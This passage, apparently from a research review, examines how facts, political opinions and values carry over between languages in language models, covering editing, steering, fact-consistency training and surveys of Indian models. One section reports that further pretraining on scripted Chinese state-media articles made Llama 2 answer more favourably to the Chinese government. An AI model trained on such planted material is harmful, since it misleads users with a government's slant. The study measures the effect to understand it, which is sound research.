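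One training experiment used Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese. The model was further pretrained on between 6,400 and 64,000 scripted Chinese news articles, then fine-tuned in English in the usual way. The new model and the base model were both asked 144 questions about China, and the experiment measured how often the new model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's. A rate of 50% would mean no change. After just 6,400 articles, the rate under Chinese prompts was almost 80%.

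They repeated the training with two other sets of Chinese documents. One was state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, covering the same topics and dates as the scripted news. The other was a random sample of CulturaX pages, excluding anything in the two news sets. All three sets made the answers more favourable, and the scripted news had the largest effect. Part of the shift therefore comes from further training on Chinese text of any kind, and the rest from the content of the articles.

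The change could be large. For example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model answered yes, as did the model trained on 64,000 random web pages. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

#### How far the shift spread

Waight and colleagues also asked the questions in traditional Chinese characters, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The shift was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Their token overlap with the simplified Chinese training articles follows the same order. A large shift in traditional Chinese isn't surprising, because it is the same language in a different script. Japanese is more interesting because it is unrelated to Chinese but uses many of the same characters.

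Waight and colleagues report that the shift also appeared under English prompts. However, they don't plot results for English, and the main article doesn't give the size of the effect, which is the most important measure of carry-over here.

Even so, the results count against completely separate stores for each language, because the shift reached English, and against one equally shared store, because the shift was larger in Japanese than in Spanish. The pattern looks more like partial sharing that depends on spelling, as Qi and colleagues found for facts.

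Two features of the design could distort that pattern. First, each model was fine-tuned in English after training on the Chinese articles. This may have moved its English answers back towards their old defaults without affecting its Chinese ones, so carry-over to English might be higher in a model without this fine-tuning. Second, the published comparison of the three document sets uses Chinese prompts, while the results for other languages come from scripted news alone, so extra training on Chinese characters of any kind could explain some of the shift in Japanese.

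This kind of rate also measures how often an answer is more favourable, not how much more favourable it is. A slight but consistent improvement in tone could produce the same 80% as a complete change of opinion. The answers about autocracy suggest that at least some changes were large.

### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from similar text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. Nine research assistants compared pairs of unlabelled answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to its English version, with both answers translated into the same language. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer about half the time, so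 the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese.

With a language model as the judge, the rates were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each developer differed more reliably between the two languages, although larger models are usually no less consistent on facts. The result was the same for real users' questions. Waight and colleagues took 822 questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

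These audits don't show what causes the difference. It might come from the training text, or the model might infer from a Chinese prompt that the user is in China and tailor its answer accordingly. Chinese prompts also led several of the models to give more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, while answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Training text explains this result more easily than a bias towards the user's own country does, since Chinese state media presumably covers Russia and North Korea more favourably than the English-language press. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model could also associate Chinese users with sympathy for Russia and tailor its answers to that.

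Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries. In each, one language dominates, and at least 70% of that language's speakers live there. The models answered about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. Where the press is less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. Where the press is freest, the difference was small or went slightly the other way. The pattern held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the language of comparison, so a peculiarity of English text can't fully explain it.

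Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison shows only a correlation. Some of the countries with the least press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with relatively little text online. A model that writes a language poorly might resort to bland official phrases, which a judge could mistake for approval. The training experiment makes it plausible that state media has a direct effect, but only for Chinese.

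#### The update with current models

The audits date from 2023 and 2024, well before publication, as co-author Solomon Messing explains in a later post. There he repeats the core studies with current models. Across 38 countries, press freedom correlates at −0.89 with how favourable the national-language answers are compared with the English ones. Every current model he tested still describes China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The new models also complete state-media phrases far more often than the old ones did, as expected of larger models.

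DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is strongly favourable to China in both English and Chinese. It ranked as the most favourable of the nine current models Messing compared in each language. He also found stock phrases from state media in some of its English answers. These matching answers don't show that an opinion spread from Chinese to English, because the developer may have trained the model to express the same opinion in both languages.

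### Training for factual consistency

Better access to facts seems to spread between languages more readily than political opinion does, judging by *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares several kinds of training on two base models with 7 billion parameters: OLMo-2, trained mostly on English, and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5. The dataset contains 58,807 facts, selected by checking about 100,000 candidates from Wikidata, a public database, and each fact is a four-option question in 12 languages. Before any of this training, OLMo-2 answered correctly in all 12 languages for only 1.7% of the test facts, and Qwen-2.5 for 5.3%.

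The training covered all 12 languages at once, so this doesn't test training in a single language. But von Rad and colleagues also tested the models on ten languages absent from the training data. They used KLAR, the open-ended questions that Liu and colleagues had put to OLMo-7B, and removed facts that overlapped with the training set.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trained the models on the correct answers. *Reinforcement learning* let them try each question eight times in every language and rewarded good sets of answers:

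reward = (correct answers) − 0.5 × (replies that match no option) + 1 if all 12 are correct

A model that picks the right option in 11 languages and a wrong one in the twelfth scores 11, while a model that is right in all 12 scores 13. The last language is worth twice as much as any other. Training concentrates on facts for which the attempts had mixed results, because the model can learn most from those.

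Continued pretraining used different material, 235.5 million tokens of parallel text in the 12 languages, mostly translated talks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after each kind of training alone. Ranked-choice scores are for the nine languages with the most training data.

| Test | Score before | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
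|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, ranked choice | 46.7% | −0.2 | +4.1 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2, free answers, trained languages | 24.6% | −7.5 | +1.3 | +8.4 |
| OLMo-2, free answers, other languages | 13.3% | −5.0 | −0.3 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, ranked choice | 54.2% | −5.2 | +6.9 | +5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5, free answers, trained languages | 47.7% | −8.8 | +2.8 | +9.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, free answers, other languages | 35.8% | −12.0 | +4.1 | +8.2 |

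For reinforcement learning, carry-over to the other languages was 70% (5.9 ÷ 8.4) in OLMo-2 and 87% (8.2 ÷ 9.4) in Qwen-2.5. The test facts weren't in the training set, so the models had most likely become better at retrieving facts they already held and at giving them in the language of the question. This supports the uneven-access hypothesis.

The alphabet also seems to matter. Among the untrained languages, OLMo-2 gained 12.6 points in Catalan, 11.5 in Dutch and 10.7 in Vietnamese, which all use the Latin script, but lost 2.1 points in Greek and 0.4 in Hebrew. However, a language can improve without its script being in the training data, or fail to improve when it is. All these figures come from one small model.

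Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo-2's score on multiple-choice questions but barely improved its free answers, even in the languages used for training. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that the model had largely learned the multiple-choice format. In Qwen-2.5, the same training also helped in languages left out of the fine-tuning, perhaps because the model's languages already shared more with each other. The gains are too small for the carry-over ratios (−23% for OLMo-2 and 146% for Qwen-2.5) to be very informative.

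Two other methods support the idea that the base model affects the result. One, CM-Align, uses a model's English answers as the standard for its other languages. It was the best method for OLMo-2, with gains of 11.8 points in trained languages and 8.9 in untrained ones, but the gains for Qwen-2.5 were smaller, at 5.6 and 3.2. This approach helps most when a model is much more accurate in English than in its other languages.

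#### Why free answers got worse

After continued pretraining, the ranked-choice scores of OLMo-2, the English-centred model, stayed almost the same, but its free answers became much worse. Qwen-2.5 got worse on both. Von Rad and colleagues think the extra pretraining disturbed how OLMo-2 produces answers but left its knowledge largely intact.

In the ranked-choice test, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of four options and takes the highest. If the answer to a Spanish question is "Londres", the model only has to give it a higher probability than three other Spanish names. In the free-answer test, "Londres" has to be more probable than anything else the model could write, including "London", and the program counts only a match with the expected answer as correct. Von Rad and colleagues found a case in the unmodified OLMo-2 where "London" ranked highly inside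 the model and "Londres" didn't.

The format of the new training text may have made such errors more common. Each example contained several translations of the same passage, one after another in random order. A model trained on this could learn to switch languages partway through a text. That would do little harm when the model ranks fixed options, but it could easily spoil a short written answer. Von Rad and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

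The damage also extended to languages outside the training data. Qwen-2.5 lost more in the ten untrained languages than in the trained ones. This loss is general, so it shouldn't be counted as carry-over.

Reinforcement learning may have improved access to the common store by making OLMo-2 rely more on English. The number of neurons that responded mainly to English rose by 38%, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by about a third. Supervised fine-tuning changed these numbers very little. Von Rad and colleagues didn't alter the neurons to test their effect, so the link between this shift and the better answers is only a correlation. If the shift did cause the improvement, the common store in this model is closer to an English store that the model learns to use in other languages than to one independent of any language.

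### What spreads and what stays

Improvements in how a model answers seem to transfer between languages most easily. A model that learns to follow a format, refuse less or reply in the user's language can do so on any topic, and often in languages it wasn't trained on. Small gains on translated surveys are therefore poor evidence of shared values.

New political content spreads less evenly, and it seems to spread more between languages that share tokens. This could be awkward for developers of national models, because continued pretraining on Welsh text, which uses the same alphabet as English, might change a model's English answers more than the Chinese articles changed Llama's. Adapting a model to Korean or Sinhala might change its English answers less than adapting it to Welsh. Nobody has compared adaptations in this way, and the difference could be small because Welsh and English share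 letters more than whole words.

The training method also matters. Von Rad and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the same facts in the same languages, but only reinforcement learning produced large gains in languages outside the training set. One likely reason is that its reward depended on the answers in all 12 languages together, a link that ordinary language adaptation lacks. A developer who wants a new norm to apply in every language probably has to train for that directly, or at least include several languages in the training data.

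For values, the evidence favours partial sharing, but it depends heavily on one experiment with an old model that was weak in Chinese. A model with stronger Chinese might transfer more of the new content to English, as Qwen-2.5 did with its gains on facts, or it might keep the two languages more separate because it was trained on more Chinese text. Repeating the state-media experiment on a current multilingual model, without the final English fine-tuning, would help decide between these possibilities. Editing a single fact in the weights is a more precise test because it changes far less of the rest of the model.

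## Experiments that change a fact or an internal state and test other languages

Changing a fact in one language and asking about it in another can show whether a model stores the fact once or separately for each language. In a large-scale test, Ifergan and colleagues took facts that a model answered correctly, such as Alan Turing's birthplace, and changed the model's weights so that it gave a false answer in one language. If an edit that makes the model answer "Leipzig" in Hebrew also makes it answer "Leipzig" in English, the model was using the same stored fact for both languages. If it still answers "London" in English, that answer comes from a source the edit didn't change.

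Their measure of sharing has the same form as their overlap measure C:

sharing from l1 to l2 = (edits that succeed in l1 and also appear in l2) ÷ (edits that succeed in l1)

The test facts come from CLIKE, a dataset that Ifergan and colleagues built from Wikidata. It has about 35,000 facts of 14 kinds in 13 languages, with three wordings of each question per language. The false answers come from other facts of the same kind, so one city replaces another. In each language, the researchers edited 500 facts that the model already knew.

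They used three editing methods. The first two, ROME and MEMIT, treat certain middle layers of a model as a lookup table. The words "Alan Turing" produce an internal state called a *key*, and the layer's weights turn the key into a *value*, which later layers use to produce "London". ROME changes one layer's weights just enough that the Turing key gives a value leading to "Leipzig". MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. The third method fine-tunes the middle layers on a single sentence containing the false answer.

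Results from the three methods correlated at 0.87, so the findings don't depend on the details of any one method. The edits were not perfectly precise. Afterwards, the models correctly answered a little over 70% of questions about unrelated facts they had known before. Some of the wrong answers would have occurred without the edits, because these models often change their answer when a question is reworded.

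### Matching answers without a shared fact

Ifergan and colleagues edited facts in four models with 7 billion parameters: BLOOM, Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2. On average, each model could recall a fact in more languages than an edit reached. For Mistral, the averages were 2.77 and 1.96 languages. Results differed widely between pairs of languages.

| Model, and languages edited → tested | Facts known in the first language that are also known in the second | False answer holds across wordings in the first language | False answer appears in the second |
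|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English → French | 55% | 59% | 54% |
| Mistral, Russian → Ukrainian | 41% | 51% | 45% |
| Mistral, Russian → English | 70% | 51% | 31% |
| Mistral, Hebrew → Arabic | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| Qwen, Chinese → English | 23% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 2, English → Chinese | 9% | 59% | 1% |

In Llama 2, edits made in English carried over to French almost as often as they held when the English prompt was reworded, which is about as much sharing as this test could detect. In Mistral, by contrast, hardly any edits made in Hebrew carried over to Arabic, even though the model recalled in Arabic three quarters of the facts it recalled in Hebrew.

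The Russian results show that more overlap between two languages does not always mean more sharing. The facts Mistral knew in Russian overlapped more with those it knew in English than with those it knew in Ukrainian, but edits made in Russian carried over to Ukrainian more often than to English. Mistral answered 38% of all the questions correctly in English and only 12% in Ukrainian, which explains the overlap, since any fact it knew in Russian was more likely to be one it also knew in English.

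The third column, which Ifergan and colleagues discuss less, helps interpret the fourth. Only 18% of Qwen's Chinese edits held when the question was reworded in Chinese, and an edit that fails after rewording is unlikely to hold in another language. Dividing the fourth column by the third gives a carry-over of 11% for that pair and 13% for Hebrew to Arabic, which is still low but higher than the raw 2% and 3%. Weak editing can't explain Llama 2's result from English to Chinese, where the same calculation gives a carry-over of about 2%.

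### Script, spelling and relatedness

In all four models, edits spread most between languages that use the same script. They spread among Latin-script languages and among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, but little between scripts, except from Cyrillic to Latin. Qi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their handful of edits.

However, CLIKE can't fully separate script from relatedness. Its Latin-script languages are English and three Romance languages, and its Cyrillic ones are all Slavic. Turkish or Vietnamese, which use the Latin script but are unrelated to English, would have made a better comparison. Ifergan and colleagues also count Hindi and Bengali as sharing the Devanagari script, but Bengali has its own script, so the moderate sharing they found from Hindi to Bengali in BLOOM (23%) is between related languages with different scripts.

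Shared spelling, rather than a shared concept, may explain some of the effect. "Alan Turing" and "Leipzig" are spelled the same in English and French, so an edit that links one string of letters to the other will work in both. In Hebrew, the model has to recognise a different string and then write the false answer in Hebrew letters. Ifergan and colleagues count only exact matches, so a model that represents Leipzig internally but can't spell it in Hebrew gets no credit.

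### Models extended to Chinese and Hebrew

Ifergan and colleagues repeated the test on a version of Llama 2 extended to Chinese and a version of Mistral extended to Hebrew. Each had extra tokens for its new script.

The paper's table of results puts a percentage with an arrow next to each score, such as "5 (29%↓)" for the Chinese model's English accuracy. These look like changes but are ratios to the base model. For example, the table marks the success rate of Chinese edits, 96%, as "252%↑", and the base model's rate elsewhere in the paper is 38%. Ninety-six is 252% of 38. Converting the ratios gives these figures:

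| Measure | Llama 2 → Chinese version | Mistral → Hebrew version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the new language | 7% → 10% | 3% → 18% |
| Accuracy in English | 17% → 5% | 31% → 10% |
| English facts also known in the new language | 5% → 22% | 2% → 18% |
| New-language facts also known in English | 15% → 12% | 35% → 13% |
| English edits that reach the new language | 1% → 4% | 1% → 6% |
| New-language edits that reach English | 1% → 2% | 2% → 10% |

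Each derivative lost about 70% of its English accuracy. The overlap from English to the new language rose several times over, but this does not by itself establish a link, because two unconnected sets of facts would give an overlap equal to the accuracy in the new language. In the Hebrew model, both are 18%. The Chinese model's overlap is about twice its Chinese accuracy, so its two sets are related, though perhaps only because the same facts are famous everywhere.

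The edits are better evidence, and at least 94% of English edits did not carry over to the new language. A developer who corrected an error in English in one of these models could not assume that its Hebrew or Chinese answers would change. Both derivatives were adapted from 2023 models in a way that badly damaged their English, so a more careful adaptation might preserve stronger links between languages. The starting accuracies are also uncertain. The paper's heat maps give different figures for Llama 2, 27% in English and 11% in Chinese, probably because they use a different scoring rule. If the 11% figure is used, the extended model gained no Chinese facts.

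The paper's abstract says that full sharing of knowledge between languages could raise accuracy in a model's best language by up to 150%, but the results section says 53%. Both figures appear in the 2024 preprint and in the version published at the NAACL conference in 2025. The models knew 42.5% of facts in at least one language and 27.6% in their best one, and 42.5 ÷ 27.6 is 1.54, so the gain would be about 54%. The 150% is presumably the same ratio mistaken for a percentage increase.

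### A common space and a faulty last step

*Lost in Multilinguality* examines internal states instead of changing facts, and its results are more favourable to sharing. Its question set, KLAR, covers 17 languages. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), the set has 2,619 facts in 20 categories, adapted from Qi and colleagues' dataset so that a model that writes left to right can supply the answer at the end.

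*Lost in Multilinguality* found that in Llama 2 and BLOOM, the internal states for the same question in two languages grew more alike from the early layers to the middle ones, even for very different languages. It then used the *logit lens*, which converts a state from partway through the model into words as if it were the final state. A language detector identified the language of the ten most likely words at each layer. Most layers handled the question in a space largely independent of its language, and the model changed to the target language only in the last few. When the model answered correctly in other languages but wrongly in the target language, the error often arose in those last layers.

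The paper's remedy is a *linear shortcut*, a fitted matrix that maps a state from before the final layers directly to the output. It improved both accuracy and consistency. If skipping the last layers recovers a right answer, the answer was available before them, so the original mistake can't be due to a missing fact.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes models as recalling facts by a reliable route centred on English and then translating the result. Some errors come from translating the answer badly, and others from failing to engage the English route. Correcting both by adding vectors to the model's internal states raised recall by over 35% in the weakest language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* reports a related improvement from putting the subject's English name in the question. This helped English-centred models most, and Japanese names worked less well. If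 the models' conceptual space were neutral between languages, the choice of name should matter less.

### Correcting internal states at run time

*Fair Fact-Checking* estimates how much of the gap between languages arises because models store facts weakly and how much because they fail to express what they store. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues gave eight models 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked whether each claim was true or false. They scored the verdicts by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages.

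Their classifier, or *probe*, which uses the models' internal states instead, scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. So the internal states held slightly weaker information in the other languages (a loss of about 0.026), and the models' verdicts reflected that information less well (a further loss of 0.021). The most extreme case was Arabic in a small Llama model, where the verdicts scored 0.523, close to guessing, while the probe scored 0.871.

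Their repair, RoSh, shifts and rotates the internal states at up to three layers. For example, true claims in English might lie to the right and false ones to the left, with the model's final step using only the left-right position. The same claims in Arabic might be separated just as well, but vertically. A quarter turn would make that separation horizontal, so the final step could use it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each rotation by matching claims with their English versions, and used the true or false labels only to choose layers.

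RoSh raised the average outside English to 0.859 and closed 75% of the gap with English. Arabic in the small Llama rose to 0.841. Matching claims with the wrong English versions before fitting made the verdicts much worse than no correction, so a random disturbance can't explain the gain. The 75% is an average over models with very different gaps. In the two smallest models, the other languages began 0.116 and 0.130 behind English, but in Qwen-32B they began only 0.006 behind, which left almost nothing to correct. All the results come from one-word verdicts, which are easier to produce than a name in Arabic.

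Other methods use less restricted corrections. INCLINE, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses as its example of a run-time method, fits a matrix at each layer that moves a weak language's states towards those of a stronger one. Latent-space intervention, which Ghorbanpour and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a small network for each layer, called an *autoencoder*, that compresses states from different languages into a common form and reconstructs them. It is meant to make answers more consistent without lowering accuracy. *Fair Fact-Checking* reports that on KLAR it added only 0.44 points of accuracy and 1.02 points of agreement with English, while RoSh added 5.63 and 5.48. Ahmad and colleagues used the rival method's data and scoring code but ran the comparison themselves, so an independent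 repeat would be useful.

Alexander Manev tried the opposite correction in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*. He wanted a model prompted in English to answer as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian when a question has more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of someone with two passports. Using Gemma 3 12B, he computed a *steering vector* from pairs of answers, one favoured in English and one favoured in the other language, and added it to the model's internal states. He compared this with a prompt telling the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant country, and with small add-ons trained on the same preferences.

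On the questions Manev was trying to change, every method moved the English answers in the intended direction in at least eight of nine comparisons. The methods differed in what else they changed. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36. Manev then gave the model 150 everyday choices, written in English, between a habit typical of the target country and an English-speaking one. The model chose the target country's habit 32.7% of the time with no intervention, 33.3% with steering, 32.7% with an add-on and 86.0% with the prompt.

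Manev concludes that the foreign perspectives were already in the model and that the prompt selected them. That seems right for knowledge of customs, but the instruction nearly tells the model which option to choose. The 86% therefore shows that Gemma can recognise a German habit, but it is weak evidence of what the model favours by default. The steering result is more interesting here, because a change that moves factual answers from one language's pattern towards another's did not change cultural choices.

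### Why edits can fail in a common space

If the middle layers are common to all languages and edits go into the middle layers, edits should spread. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out why they often don't. An edit by ROME acts on whatever resembles the key it was made for. Suppose that an English question produces the key k₁ and its Hindi version k₂. The edited layer then adds to the Hindi state a fraction α of what it adds to the English one:

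α = (k₁ᵀ S⁻¹ k₂) ÷ (k₁ᵀ S⁻¹ k₁)

Here S summarises the keys that ordinary English text produces. α is 1 when the two keys are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, α for German peaked at about 0.4 around layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 at every layer, so the Hindi question barely triggers the English edit.

Even a matching key wouldn't be enough. Call the change that the edit writes in English r₁, and the change that Hindi would need r₂. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part along r₁, of length γ relative to r₁, and a part r⊥ at right angles to it. The shortfall in Hindi is then

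|r₂ − αr₁|² ÷ |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² ÷ |r₁|²

With invented values of γ = 0.3, α = 0.05 and a perpendicular part 0.9 times as long as r₁, the two terms are 0.06 and 0.81. Matching keys better can remove only the first term. In the models tested, the second term was the main obstacle, because the English edit points mostly in a different direction from the one Hindi needs. Extra training to align the languages made α considerably larger, but it gave mixed gains in how far edits spread and somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

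Verma and colleagues describe the obstacle as growing with distance between languages, but α was higher for Chinese than for Hindi, even though Hindi, unlike Chinese, is distantly related to English. The amount of training text in each language may matter more. In their tests, AlphaEdit, a newer relative of MEMIT, succeeded in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German and 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. These rates look far higher than Ifergan and colleagues' figures across scripts, but an edit counts as a success if the false answer merely becomes more probable than the true one. A model with no information about either answer in Hindi would meet that standard about half the time. With ROME, on the same questions, edits made in English succeeded more often when tested in German (73%) than in English (51%).

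They also note that the layer these methods edit may not be where the model stores the fact. If the model can reach a fact by several routes, an edit can redirect the English route without changing the fact or the Hindi route. Ifergan and colleagues raise the same possibility in their limitations section. A model could therefore store facts in common across languages even if edits rarely spread between them, so the test is much more informative when an edit spreads than when it doesn't.

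A common space is equally compatible with separate stores of facts for each language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested models that were each trained separately on one language and shared no weights. A rotation fitted on news text could still transfer facts between them. Copying the right internal state within a model switched its answer from one country's capital to another's 98% of the time. A rotated state from the English model did so for 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random numbers. Models of different languages seem to arrange countries and capitals in similar ways because they learn about the same world. If two separate models can do this, so can two separate stores inside one model, so similar middle layers and the success of RoSh's rotations can't rule out separate stores.

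*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) shows another way that languages can share an internal space without their contents matching. Its toy models learned arithmetic in two invented languages with 113 numbers each. The models represented both languages' answers in closely overlapping parts of that space. But after training on addition and subtraction, reading one language's answers with the other's number words gave the matching number only about 1% of the time, which is about chance.

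#### Tests that don't depend on editing

Disabling a fact avoids some of the problems with replacing it, since the model doesn't have to write a new answer in another script. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) finds the neurons that matter for a fact in one language, disables them and asks about the fact in another. It excludes answers spelled the same in both languages. Disabling the neurons found in the first language damaged recall more than disabling neurons for a different fact, so the languages share something specific to the fact. Disabling neurons found in the test language usually did much more damage. The paper concludes that languages share factual knowledge only in part.

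*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls the training text instead. It continues pretraining an English base model on Persian text, after removing every mention of the people and things in the test from that text, so anything the resulting model knows about them in Persian must come from English. The test used wrong answers chosen to prevent guessing by association, and the paper found very limited signs of transfer. Persian is a hard case because it uses a different script and shares almost no vocabulary with English, but the same difficulty applies to many national models.

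These two results make it unlikely that low sharing across scripts is only an artifact of the editing methods. Models of this size most plausibly represent concepts in a common way across languages but store some facts once and others separately for each language, and their access to a stored fact depends heavily on how names are written. Larger models may share more. The editing and disabling results all come from small models, and the leading models transfer facts known in only one language much better than these experiments would predict.

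### Applying the test to moral judgments

The experiments above concern facts and customs, while *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies bias, which is closer to values. The researchers trained an autoencoder on parallel scripts of TED talks to build a common space for the multilingual model Aya Expanse, then applied two debiasing methods inside that space. In tests on English, French, German and Dutch, this reduced bias more, and the reduction carried over better to other languages, than applying the methods directly to the model's internal states. However, all four languages use the Latin script and three are Germanic, so carry-over should be easier among them than among less similar languages.

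A moral version of Ifergan and colleagues' test would take a verdict that a model gives in both English and Korean, such as that a doctor may not lie to a dying patient, reverse it in English and ask again in Korean. ROME and MEMIT are poorly suited to this because they attach a new object to a named subject, such as "Alan Turing", and a verdict on a doctor's lie has no such subject. The verdict may also not be stored in a single place. Li and colleagues found that a model's verdicts depend on how much weight it gives to harm, loyalty and other considerations, so reversing one verdict might mean changing a weight that affects hundreds of others.

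A direction in the internal states would be a more suitable target. Researchers could find the direction that separates permissible from impermissible acts in English, shift the model's internal states along it while the model processes Korean dilemmas, and see whether the Korean verdicts change as much as the English ones. They would also need to check that answers to factual yes-or-no questions do not change, since the shift may only make the model answer "yes" more often. Even if the effect carried over to Korean, the model might store moral judgments separately for each language with similar geometry, as with the rotated capitals, so carry-over from a lasting change to the weights would be stronger evidence. Running the same test on a base model and its language-adapted derivative would show whether adaptation had weakened the connection between the two languages' verdicts.

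## Value surveys of national and regional models

The simplest way to study a national model's values is to give it an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of the country's people. If the answers look American, they could have come from an American base model, the adaptation data, or web text that nearly every developer trains on. To tell these sources apart, researchers need to compare the model with its own base and with models that have no American base.

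### Six Indian models

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested six models made for Indian users and six global ones, including GPT-4o. The Indian models have different origins:

| Indian model | Base model | Adaptation | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M, 24B | Mistral 3.1, 24B | Fine-tuning on Indian-language data | Hindi and 9 others |
| Aryabhatta, 8B | Gemma, 7B | Fine-tuning on Indian-language data | Hindi and 8 others |
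| Airavata, 7B | Llama 2, 7B | Fine-tuning, largely on machine-translated English instructions | Hindi |
| Gajendra, 7B | Llama 2, 7B | The same | Hindi |
| Nanda, 10B | Llama 3 | Machine-translated English instructions and a little native Hindi text | Hindi |
| Krutrim-2, 12B | Apparently none | Apparently pretrained from scratch in India | Hindi and 21 others |

The study included the bases of the first four models, so only those four can show what adaptation changed.

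Agarwal and colleagues asked the models the questions in English, in English with an instruction to answer as an average Indian, and in Hindi with the instructions left in English. They also tried prompts entirely in Hindi, but kept these for only one test because most models followed them so badly. They used GPT-4o to translate the questions.

The first test placed each model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces ten World Values Survey questions to two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, the other from survival to self-expression. India is in the traditional, survival-oriented corner, and no model landed there. With plain English prompts, the United States was closer to India than any Indian model was. This result is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that an average American is a better proxy for Indian values than any Indian model.

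The claim depends on the prompt. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is. Its base, Mistral 3.1, was closer still, so Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the base model rather than the Indian training. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer to India on average, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States, which lies in roughly the same direction from where they started.

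The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree. For each question, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the answer options and compared them with the shares of people choosing each option:

similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance

Identical distributions score 1. A model's *tilt* is its similarity to Indian opinion minus its similarity to American opinion, so a negative tilt means the model is closer to American opinion. Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda had a statistically significant American tilt when prompted in English, and the other three Indian models were close to neutral. 53% of Indians said military rule would be a good way to govern, while 63% of Americans said it would be very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

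The best-known claim does not hold on this test. Indian and American opinion had an average similarity of 0.48, while four of the six Indian models (Nanda, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) scored between 0.54 and 0.61 with Indian opinion. By this measure, those four are better proxies for Indians than Americans are. The researchers chose questions on which the two countries differ, which puts Americans at a disadvantage, but the result still shows how much the ranking depends on the measure.

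A model can also score high without sharing anyone's opinions. On the military-rule question, leaving refusals aside, a model that gave each of the four options a 25% chance would score roughly 0.85 against Indians' answers and 0.65 against Americans'. It would beat most models that strongly favour one answer.

### Each model beside its own base

The paper's appendix gives similarity scores for all the models in both languages, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible for four pairs. These are the average similarities to Indian and American opinion, with the base's score first:

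| Base → derivative | English, India | English, US | Hindi, India | Hindi, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.47 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.60 |

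The derivatives came closer to both Indian and American opinion, in both languages. A change in how the models spread probability over the options might explain this, because a less confident model is penalised less in comparisons with either public. New Indian values would not have that effect.

Gemma tilted towards the United States by 0.11 in English, while Aryabhatta tilted towards India by 0.02. This makes Aryabhatta look like the biggest success, but it may just be worse than Gemma at choosing between options. In a separate etiquette test, models judged whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, with three possible answers. When the prompt stated the relevant rule, Gemma got 64% of the Indian scenarios right and Aryabhatta got 42%, while random guessing would score 33%. Airavata and Gajendra, the other two apparently neutral models, scored 41% and 39%.

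Sarvam-M is a better case because it answers such questions reasonably well. Its American tilt was −0.11 in English and −0.05 in Hindi, against −0.10 and −0.07 for its base model, Mistral. The adaptation seems to have left the tilt almost unchanged in both languages, although other features of the answers changed. The tilt was weaker in Hindi than in English for the unadapted Mistral too, so the Indian training didn't cause that difference.

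Sarvam-M kept its base model's opinions, which fits the idea that derived models do so by default. This is not evidence of a shared conceptual core, because nothing indicates that Sarvam-M's training data contradicted those opinions.

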